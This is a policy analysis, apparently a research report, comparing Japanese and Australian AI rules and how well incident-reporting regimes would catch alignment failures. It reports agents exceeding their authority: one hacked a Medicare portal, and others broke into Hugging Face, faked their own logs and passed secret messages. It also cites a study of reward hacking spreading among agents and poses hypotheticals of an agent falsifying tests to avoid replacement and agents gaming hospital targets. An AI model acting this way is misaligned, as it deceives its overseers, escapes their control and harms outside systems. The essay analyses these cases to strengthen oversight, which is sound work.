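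*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, which the Act leaves out. The decision resembles the gap test that other governments apply before they have an AI law. Ten days later Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the Seoul seminar that the Act did not deal adequately with accidents caused by agents. But Jeong warned against adding rules merely because someone expects a problem, and wanted the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule first.

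## Japan and Australia: a law that investigates, and mandatory rules proposed then dropped

Japan also has an AI law in force, but unlike South Korea's, it sets no computing threshold and carries no fines. It mainly promotes AI, though it also provides for the government to study cases where AI has harmed people. Australia's government proposed ten binding rules for AI in September 2024, then set them aside in December 2025 and relied on existing laws. But by November 2026 it was planning a law for frontier developers.

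### Japan's law for studying cases

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Japan AI Promotion Act Business Guidelines v1.2*, a post on TIMEWELL's company blog. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the Act's basic principles in its *APAC AI Watch Series* (2025). Lawmakers wanted to keep the country's AI industry competitive, but accepted that improper use of AI could encourage crime, leak personal information and infringe copyright.

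Article 16 requires the state to analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, work out countermeasures, and use the results to guide and advise businesses. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes this as the "investigation and analysis of risk cases".

For example, software that scores job interviews might mark down applicants with a regional accent. Officials who heard about it could ask the company how the software works, and Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. The officials could then warn other employers about the fault and advise the company to fix it. If the company refused to cooperate, the government could issue formal guidance and might publish information about the case, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The Act has no penalties, so the government could not fine the company under it.

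Publicity may be enough for a Japanese employer that cares about its reputation and deals with the same ministries every year, but a developer in California has less to lose from a critical notice in Tokyo.

The Act partly avoids India's circular problem, in which collecting the evidence for a law required a law. Japan passed a mild law first, so its officials can ask for information with some legal backing. But they have to know about a case before they can ask. Articles 7 and 16, as the law firms describe them, do not require companies to report failures, so officials will hear mostly about those that victims, journalists or the police have already noticed. The provision suits harms like the sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok in early 2026, because the victims could see what had happened to them.

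The Act also doesn't say how many cases, or how serious a case, would justify stricter rules. Officials could find the same fault in fifty companies, advise all fifty, and still not have to propose penalties. Singapore has no such threshold either, but unlike Singapore, Japan gives somebody the job of collecting the evidence.

Victims can also use older laws. Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, explains that under the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights must pay compensation. Manufacturers are liable for defective products that cause death, injury or damage to property. A lawsuit can make useful evidence public, but only if a victim knows that AI was involved.

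Japan's government has been adding to its capacity to study AI. TIMEWELL reports that the cabinet approved the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, with more than ¥1 trillion of investment and an expansion of Japan's AI safety institute towards 200 staff. A larger institute could test a model itself rather than rely on the developer's account of what went wrong. On 31 March 2026 two ministries published new voluntary guidelines for business, which cover AI agents and robots for the first time.

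### Ten guardrails for high-risk AI

Australia's government began with a much stronger claim about the evidence. In its 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that consultations had shown the regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. *Responsible use of AI*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, lists most of them. Companies would have to test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, let people oversee and intervene in them, tell users about AI-generated content and decisions, give those affected a way to challenge the outcome, and keep records that outsiders could check.

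The department did not propose a fixed list of high-risk uses like Brazil's. Organisations would judge their own uses by considering the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly important interests;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

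They would also have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. In the department's examples, software that decides from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Rostering software fell in between because it might ignore an employee's duty to care for a relative. The department set no number or test score for severity, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same rostering software. It asked the public whether a list of high-risk uses would be clearer.

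The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined as models that people can use or adapt "for a variety of purposes". It reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a risk becomes foreseeable "it may be too late to apply preventative measures". But it asked whether to single out high-risk models by training compute, and mentioned both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

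Applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model would avoid the weakness of South Korea's threshold, since a developer couldn't escape them by training more efficiently. But they would also apply to a small model that a university gives away, unless the government adapted them for such cases. The department based its definition on one in AIDA, the Canadian bill that later lapsed.

The department also gave reasons why existing law fell short. Many laws are written on the assumption that a human acts or decides, so it is unclear whether the developer or the user of an AI system is responsible for what it does. People harmed by an AI system may be unable to prove it because they can't see how the system works. Regulators had little insight into how developers train their models, and some breaches had no adequate remedy. These are the kind of gaps the gap test requires, although the department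 identified them largely from submissions to an earlier consultation rather than from a review of each law.

The department was more tentative about loss of control. It said AI agents were limited or at an early stage, and that the likelihood and severity of losing control of them were unclear because there was little research.

### The Productivity Commission's gap test

The Productivity Commission, an independent adviser to the Australian government on economic policy, argued in 2025 that the government should delay the guardrails until it had completed a review of gaps in existing law. This is a strict form of the gap test, because the review would have to be finished before Parliament acts.

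There are sensible reasons to review existing law first. An employer that rejects women because of a biased CV scanner may already be breaking discrimination law, and a second set of duties would add paperwork without protecting anyone. Amending the older law may also be quicker. But the test depends on what counts as a completed review. The department had described several gaps in 2024, and a reviewer could always ask to check another statute while the technology kept changing.

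One of the reviews, TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (July 2025), found that the legislation within its scope was likely to need only minor changes. This supports the Commission, which wanted the reviews to come before the guardrails. But it added that where gaps do exist, economy-wide safeguards such as the proposed guardrails might help.

Evidence about AI agents was also available. In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a survey of experts on five threats from general-purpose AI. The group's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the experts rated government measures against unauthorised actions by agents as inadequate, and 11 per cent rated them adequate. A campaign group has an interest in such a result, and expert opinion is weaker evidence than a real incident.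 But ten months later, the problem the experts had identified affected the Australian government's own computers.

The government took a position close to the Commission's in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, much as Singapore does. According to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, the government promised to respond to challenges "as they arise" and as its understanding of AI evolved. This promise commits it to almost nothing specific. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes MinterEllison as saying that heavy regulation was "paused", but companies would still face higher expectations for testing and oversight.

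The government pledged A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the institute's job as monitoring and testing AI capabilities, sharing information about risks and harms, and giving independent advice to regulators. It would also "advise where updates to legislation might be needed", according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Giving one body the task of finding gaps should make the gap test easier to satisfy, but the government did not say how large a gap the institute would have to find or what ministers would do with its advice.

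### The change of policy in July 2026

The plan lasted about seven months. On 10 July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, was still defending it. He said the government would pursue AI safety through every relevant regulator, using existing laws and strengthening them where necessary, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

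Five days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a change of direction in a speech at the University of Sydney. *Australian AI Update*, by the international law firm White & Case, describes a move from voluntary standards to mandatory Australian AI Standards, with legislation expected early in 2027. The firm concluded that the government now thought AI needed "purpose-built regulation". Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work.

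No finding about AI safety clearly caused this. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, interprets the speech as an attempt to attract investment in frontier AI while setting conditions for access to the Australian market. According to White & Case, the standards would also cover copyright and data centres' obligations. Neither subject has much to do with whether an AI system does what its developer intended. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that on 20 July ministers added a list of consumer safety priorities, including a legal duty on AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm.

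An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website before the July announcement, but the government did not know. The break-in therefore can't explain the announcement, although it is sometimes presented as the start of Australia's change of policy. Its influence is much easier to see in what the government proposed in November.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

The agent was working inside OpenAI on a task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a health research agency and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

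OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The institute, which the government had created to watch for such risks, was among the last to hear, and it heard only because OpenAI had searched its own records and chosen to report the incident.

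The incident looks like an alignment failure, since nobody had asked the agent to break in and breaking in helped it finish its task. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". The company had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. Albanese said the incident was minor in terms of personal privacy but still serious.

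Australians then argued about whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Sparke Helmore examined how criminal and privacy law might apply in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for a prosecution. By November OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report that the news site Bot Mutiny relays in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One likely difficulty is that hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

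The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Staff weren't sure how unusual the incident was, so nobody considered early on what it meant for policy. An official who treats such an incident as an ordinary software flaw will fix the flaw and may never ask why the agent attacked.

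One of the reviewers' eighteen recommendations was that the government consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of AI safety problems "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour". This wording comes much closer to alignment failure than most official definitions in other countries, because it does not require that anyone suffer harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the reviewers also wanted the government to explore legal protection for developers that report near misses. Another option was a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, which would avoid the question of what the company intended.

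On 10 November Albanese accepted all eighteen recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents to the government quickly, and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. The regulator could impose significant penalties. According to Bot Mutiny, companies would also have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards.

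There is good evidence that the incident shaped these proposals. The government had commissioned a review of it, and the planned duties match what went wrong. But White & Case already expected legislation in early 2027 before anyone in government knew of the breach, so the incident probably changed the content of the law more than the decision to legislate.

The November plan also fits the incident better than the 2024 guardrails would have. The guardrails mostly covered systems that companies release or deploy, whereas this agent was running inside OpenAI, so security controls during development are more relevant. Even so, Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The government defines frontier companies only as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six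 Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). By early December it had not published a bill, and under many of the recommendations it accepted, it need only "consider" or "explore" a measure.

### Who has to show what

The two countries have assigned the work of producing evidence in quite different ways, and Australia has done so three times.

| Approach | Who must show what | What can follow |
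|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Officials look for cases in which AI has infringed people's rights | Guidance, advice and publicity |
| Australia's proposed guardrails, 2024 | Companies judge whether a use is high-risk and document that they have made it safe | Binding duties before and after release |
| The Productivity Commission's gap test, 2025 | Whoever wants a new law shows that existing laws fall short | Changes to existing laws, or a new law as a later step |
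| Australia's frontier AI plan, November 2026 | Frontier developers report incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models | Significant penalties |

Under the gap test, the people who bear the burden of proof usually have the least access to the evidence. Nobody in Australia could have used the Medicare incident to argue for a law in July, because only OpenAI had the records. Japan's approach is better in this respect, since officials can start asking questions without first proving that a law has failed. But if an agent had broken into a Japanese ministry's website, officials there would have been no better informed. Once told, they could have investigated and given advice, but the developer would have faced no penalty under the Act for waiting three months to tell them.

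Both countries find it harder to deal with an AI failure that has no intruder and no victim. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to plan pump repairs, and its engineers start testing a rival product. The agent reads about the test in emails it is allowed to see, and alters the results to make the rival look worse. An engineer notices before the company chooses between the two products. This is a clear alignment failure, because the agent deceived its operators to avoid being replaced. But it used only the company's own systems, nobody was hurt and no personal data leaked, so the incident probably broke no law.

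The case falls outside the main purpose of Article 16 of Japan's law because nobody's rights have been infringed. If the engineer told officials about it, they could still choose to study it as a risk and warn other water companies. Under Australia's December 2025 plan, the water regulator would have had no breach to investigate. The AI Safety Institute might have taken an interest, but one odd trial result at one company would be weak evidence of a gap in the law. The guardrails proposed in 2024 would have helped more, because water supply is a likely high-risk setting and the company would have had to monitor the agent and keep records. Anyone who checked those records would have seen the altered results.

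The November plan could bring the case to the government's attention, but only if the final law covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The planned duties fall on frontier developers, so the government would also depend on the water company telling the developer what its agent had done. If the engineer corrected the figures and bought the other product without telling the developer, the developer would have nothing to report.

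Australian officials have at least started to warn organisations about this kind of behaviour. In September the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, an alert with advice on reducing the risk. Two years earlier the industry department had treated loss of control as a possibility that few people had studied.

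## Whether incident reports would reveal alignment failures

South Korea's AI law requires incident reports from the developers of the largest models, Australia plans a similar duty, and India wants a voluntary database. A government can use such reports as evidence for a law only if they cover the relevant events. Alignment failures are easy to miss because many hurt nobody, and often only the company running the AI system can find out what the system did.

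### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents;
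- how far a danger must develop before it counts, from a flaw in a system to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who may learn the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or penalising it.

Few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because an engineer who expects a fine has a reason not to report. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

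Whether incident reports reveal alignment failures depends heavily on who can file them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its waiting list, and the agent closes cases early to meet a target. A nurse might notice that patients are missing from the list. The hospital's IT staff have records of what the agent did, and the developer can test whether the model does the same thing elsewhere. A system limited to developers' reports may omit what the nurse noticed, and users' reports alone may not reveal the cause. Aviation shows the value of drawing on several sources. One study estimated that American authorities receive reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim note that most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

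Whether a report reveals an alignment failure also depends on the type of incident the form was written for. In AI, security usually means protecting a system from outsiders, and safety means preventing the system from harming them. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim has a security incident and the developer has a safety incident. On a form written for cyberattacks, the victim will have to say who the attacker was and how to fix the hole, but probably not why an AI agent attacked without instructions.

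*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary American reporting hub whose reports would record whether an incident arose organically or from intentional misuse. This would separate alignment failures and ordinary malfunctions from crimes committed with AI, though not from each other.

### Near misses

Most safety incidents cause no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI incidents were similar, a government that collected only harmful events could miss more than 99 per cent of the evidence.

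Near misses may be harder to collect in AI than in aviation. A pilot knows when another plane has passed too close, but a manager whose AI agent has hidden a mistake may think that everything went well. Collecting them may also be more urgent, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and a flaw that causes a near miss could cause real damage in many places within days.

A duty to report near misses must also define them clearly, or officials will receive either almost no reports or too many trivial ones. Ortega (2025) argues in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead" lacks this clarity. Staff at an AI company who find that someone is about to use their system to attack a water treatment plant may not know how plausible serious harm is, especially if nobody on duty understands water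 treatment.

Nuclear regulators avoid that judgement by listing the events that operators must report. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify the regulator because a secondary containment facility, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of service for eight hours, even though there was no sign that a meltdown was coming. A similar rule for AI might require developers to report any failure in their monitoring of an agent, regardless of what the agent did in the meantime.

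### Mandatory and voluntary reports

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs it, and airlines trust NASA partly because it doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

American rail officials copied this design and also put NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

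AI developers may behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A middle power would probably find it even harder to persuade foreign developers to participate.

Mandatory reporting systems usually cover serious harm, such as a death or a plane crash, and they produce reports. Manufacturers submit an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in the main American database on drugs and medical devices because the law requires it. But companies exploit vague wording. Carmakers under investigation for safety defects denied that the faults were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for those same faults. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report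 thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

A government could combine mandatory and voluntary reporting by requiring reports of a short list of clearly defined events and protecting people who report anything else. In a survey of physicians, 72 per cent said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

### Three cases under the eight countries' rules

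Three cases show what the countries' existing and proposed rules would pick up.

In the first, a developer is testing an agent in an isolated environment. The agent gets out, does no damage, and the staff bring it back.

In the second, a company uses agents that learn to game their targets, for example by marking work as finished when it isn't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how such cheating spreads. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

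In the third, a model attacks computer systems that nobody told it to attack. Lee Hui Ying, a member of Singapore's parliament, raised this problem in August 2026, citing reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. MDDI (2026) referred her to an answer from 5 May, more than two months before OpenAI disclosed the events she asked about.

The table shows whether anyone would have to report each case as an incident or, in India, whether anyone could. Several entries are judgements about unfinished or untested rules.

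| Country and rule | Agent leaves its test environment | Agents game their targets | Model attacks other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, proposed voluntary database | Not under the OECD's definition; probably under the glossary's | Only if harm follows, unless officials use the glossary's definition | Yes, if it causes harm |
| United Kingdom, cyber bill as introduced | No | No | Yes, if it seriously affects a regulated organisation |
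| Singapore, current rules | No apparent duty | No apparent duty | No apparent duty on the developer |
| Brazil, stalled AI bill | No, because laboratory tests are exempt | Only if it endangers life, rights or infrastructure | Probably, if the damage is serious |
| Canada, Bills C-34 and C-36 | No | No | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Perhaps, as a new risk from a covered model | Perhaps, as a new risk from a covered model | Probably, if a covered model causes a "serious" incident |
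| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No duty | No duty | No duty, though officials may study the case |
| Australia, plan of November 2026 | Yes, if the law covers misaligned behaviour | Yes, if it covers such behaviour and the developer finds out | Probably |

Incident reports are most likely to reveal the third case because it has a victim outside the company. Even so, a victim may not know whose AI system was responsible. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but a hospital or a small firm might well have reported a human hacker.

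The second case may be the hardest for incident reports to reveal. If two hundred agents each falsify a few minor records, no single event is serious, and a company that assesses them one at a time could reasonably report none. Vaid's results suggest that the pattern across agents matters more. Rules for reporting individual incidents could miss that pattern unless they also require companies to report the total.

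### California's "critical safety incident"

California's lawmakers had advanced models in mind when they wrote their definition. Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The definition has four categories:

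- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

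A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of them to require it while the bill was in progress, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody got hurt.

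The fourth category comes close to describing an alignment failure, but an incident must meet several conditions at once to qualify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the category to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

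Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking in a controlled setting, so the test was arguably not designed to provoke deception. The catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

On 10 August a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", as Pho reported for Mission Local. Later that month the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings are much better evidence of deception than the public had in July, though they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. They also support Arnold and Llerena's main objection,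 which is that a developer or an official may need a full investigation to decide whether an incident is reportable, even though the report is meant to tell the government that something needs investigating.

The fourth category also applies only if the model deceives its developer, so it excludes an agent that deceives only the hospital or bank using it. Most of the world's deployed agents work for such customers. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

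California learned of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's public disclosure. The incident was apparently not serious enough to require a report, but the state still acted on it. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September the governor ordered new safety rules amid alarm over such incidents (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). By mid-November the state had sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards and monitoring had let experimental agents reach outside systems (News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

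### The EU's rules and code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. An AI system's incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of these harms, as DLA Piper (2025) summarises them:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
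- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should reassure some company lawyers, but it doesn't give developers the protection from punishment that pilots have.

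The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, and asks for a first report within five days. California would count the theft or escape of a model under its weights category only if someone died or was injured. The EU's code is therefore better suited to catching an escaped model early. It is less suited to revealing the agents that game their targets, because their cheating doesn't breach computer security and may not cause serious harm.

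OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report it, but may not require reports of future incidents. If the same agents had escaped and found nothing worth attacking, OpenAI would have had the same problem with its models but a much weaker duty to tell anyone.

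This definition is in some tension with the EU's own aims. The European Commission says a related reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems, is meant to "detect risks early". A regulator that waits for serious harm can still detect a risk before it causes greater harm, but usually too late to protect the first victims.

### Failures inside the developer

The Hugging Face incident began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena expect more cases like it, because developers are usually the first to use their best models and may run them with fewer safeguards. They want reporting laws to give governments more information about models that the public cannot use.

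California already requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These assessments could warn officials about a dangerous model before any incident occurs. But if the law sets no minimum standard for an assessment, a company can avoid awkward findings by testing less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements and regular reporting dates, so that companies don't rush assessments before a release.

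Officials may also need the power to investigate, since a company can report an incident without explaining it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They found that agents had faked activity logs, which could mislead an investigator, so a regulator would want records that the agents could not change.

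The record of voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI published the incident within days of Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later publicised other cases in which agents had acted without authority. But the public learned from Reuters in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May. According to Mission Local, California's law did not cover that incident either.

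A middle power has few or no frontier laboratories of its own, so it would need to require reports from any developer that sells in its market, even about models that are not on sale. Australia's plan could work this way. A developer would probably object that a customer's government should have no say over what happens inside its laboratory. Australia could reply that the agent in the Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI when it reached an Australian government system.

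### Ortega's proposal

Ortega, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, suggests a different way to define an incident. The proposal has three phases:

- Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat, such as a major cyberattack or loss of control. Any later event that weakens a claim in this document is an incident.
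- The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
- The agency then investigates, with access to the model and the company's documents, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

If a developer has claimed that its agents can't get past their access controls and one does, the claim was wrong and the event is reportable, even if the agent did no damage. Nobody has to decide why the agent did it or how bad the consequences might have been. Similarly, American biology laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill.

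This definition suits alignment failures better than one based on harm, because an alignment failure often shows that a developer was wrong about its own model. But developers could reduce their duties by claiming as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and companies would argue about that.

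The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss an escape during a laboratory test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar documents for internal use. Unless the developer had claimed that its model reliably follows instructions, the proposal would probably also miss the agents that falsify minor records, because their cheating doesn't threaten national security.

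A middle power could adopt part of this idea without the whole system. Australia already plans to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks. If it also required them to report any event that contradicts a claim in those frameworks, it would not need to define "misaligned behaviour" in law.

### A British amendment on new kinds of failure

Before the events of the summer, British MPs considered a definition based on novelty. On 5 February 2026, a House of Commons committee debated amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The MP Iqbal Mohamed had tabled them, and the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved them so the committee could discuss them.

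The main amendment would have added to the bill's incident-reporting rules the question of whether an incident involved "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" and whether autonomous or adaptive AI systems had materially contributed. It expressly included failures whose effects had been reduced or prevented. Other amendments would have required details of the AI systems involved. The national cyber incident response team would have had to pass technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

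New kinds of failure are useful to report because existing safeguards are least likely to cover them. The bill's wording was also broad enough to include many alignment failures, since it didn't depend on harm or on the AI system's purpose. But a water company would need to know what had happened at other water companies to say whether a failure was new to the sector. The bill also didn't cover AI developers, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report an agent's escape from a test.

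Kanishka Narayan, the minister, understood the concern but opposed the amendments. He argued that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and did not single out any other source of risk for reporting, so singling out AI would give it undue priority. Spencer withdrew the main amendment without a vote.

Narayan's argument is reasonable for most cyberattacks, because a hospital whose records are locked needs the same help whether or not the attacker used AI. It is weaker when the AI system itself is the cause, because investigators need to know which model was involved and what else runs on it. The government seems to have partly accepted this by October, when it was considering near-miss reporting.

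### How many reports would one country receive?

Even a good definition may produce very few reports in a single country. The following calculation uses invented figures to show why:

expected reports = serious events worldwide × share noticed × share of those reported × share within the country

Suppose 20 serious alignment failures occur worldwide in a year. Somebody notices 30 per cent of them, which leaves 6. Those who notice report 20 per cent of those, which gives 1.2 reports. If 5 per cent of the events fall within one country, its government can expect 0.06 reports a year, or about one every 17 years.

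If the events are independent, the chance of receiving at least one report in a year is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6 per cent. The table uses different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected reports a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 6% |
| Twice as many serious events | 0.12 | 11% |
| Somebody notices every event | 0.2 | 18% |
| 91% of noticed events lead to a report, as with wildlife strikes | 0.27 | 24% |
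| Countries with half of all events share their reports | 0.6 | 45% |
| All countries share their reports | 1.2 | 70% |
| All countries share, and 91% of noticed events lead to a report | 5.5 | Over 99% |

Doubling any one of the four figures doubles the expected number of reports, but some figures can increase more than others. Better monitoring can raise the share noticed from 30 to at most 100 per cent, a little over threefold. A perfect reporting law can increase the share reported fivefold, and full international sharing can increase the reports available to one government twentyfold. The country's share of events therefore matters most in this example, but it is also the figure a middle power can least change by itself.

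The number of events is the most uncertain figure. If there were 300 near misses for each serious event, the world would have 6,000 a year. If people noticed only 3 per cent of those and reported 2 per cent of what they noticed, one country would still expect 0.18 near-miss reports a year, three times as many as it would expect from serious events. So a broader definition that includes near misses could help a country with no partners to share reports with, although its officials would have to sort the useful reports from the rest.

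The same figures show that a government can conclude little from a lack of reports. If the number of serious events rose from 20 to 100 a year, the country would expect 0.3 reports a year, with a 74 per cent chance of receiving none in any given year. A minister who waited for reports to show that AI was becoming more dangerous could easily miss the increase.

Real events may also come in clusters, because many copies of a model share the same flaw. If the 20 events came in two groups of ten, and each group was reported to the government either in full or not at all, the expected number of reports would stay at 0.06, but the chance of receiving any would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Any reports would arrive in batches of ten, and officials could mistake a single flaw for a sudden trend.

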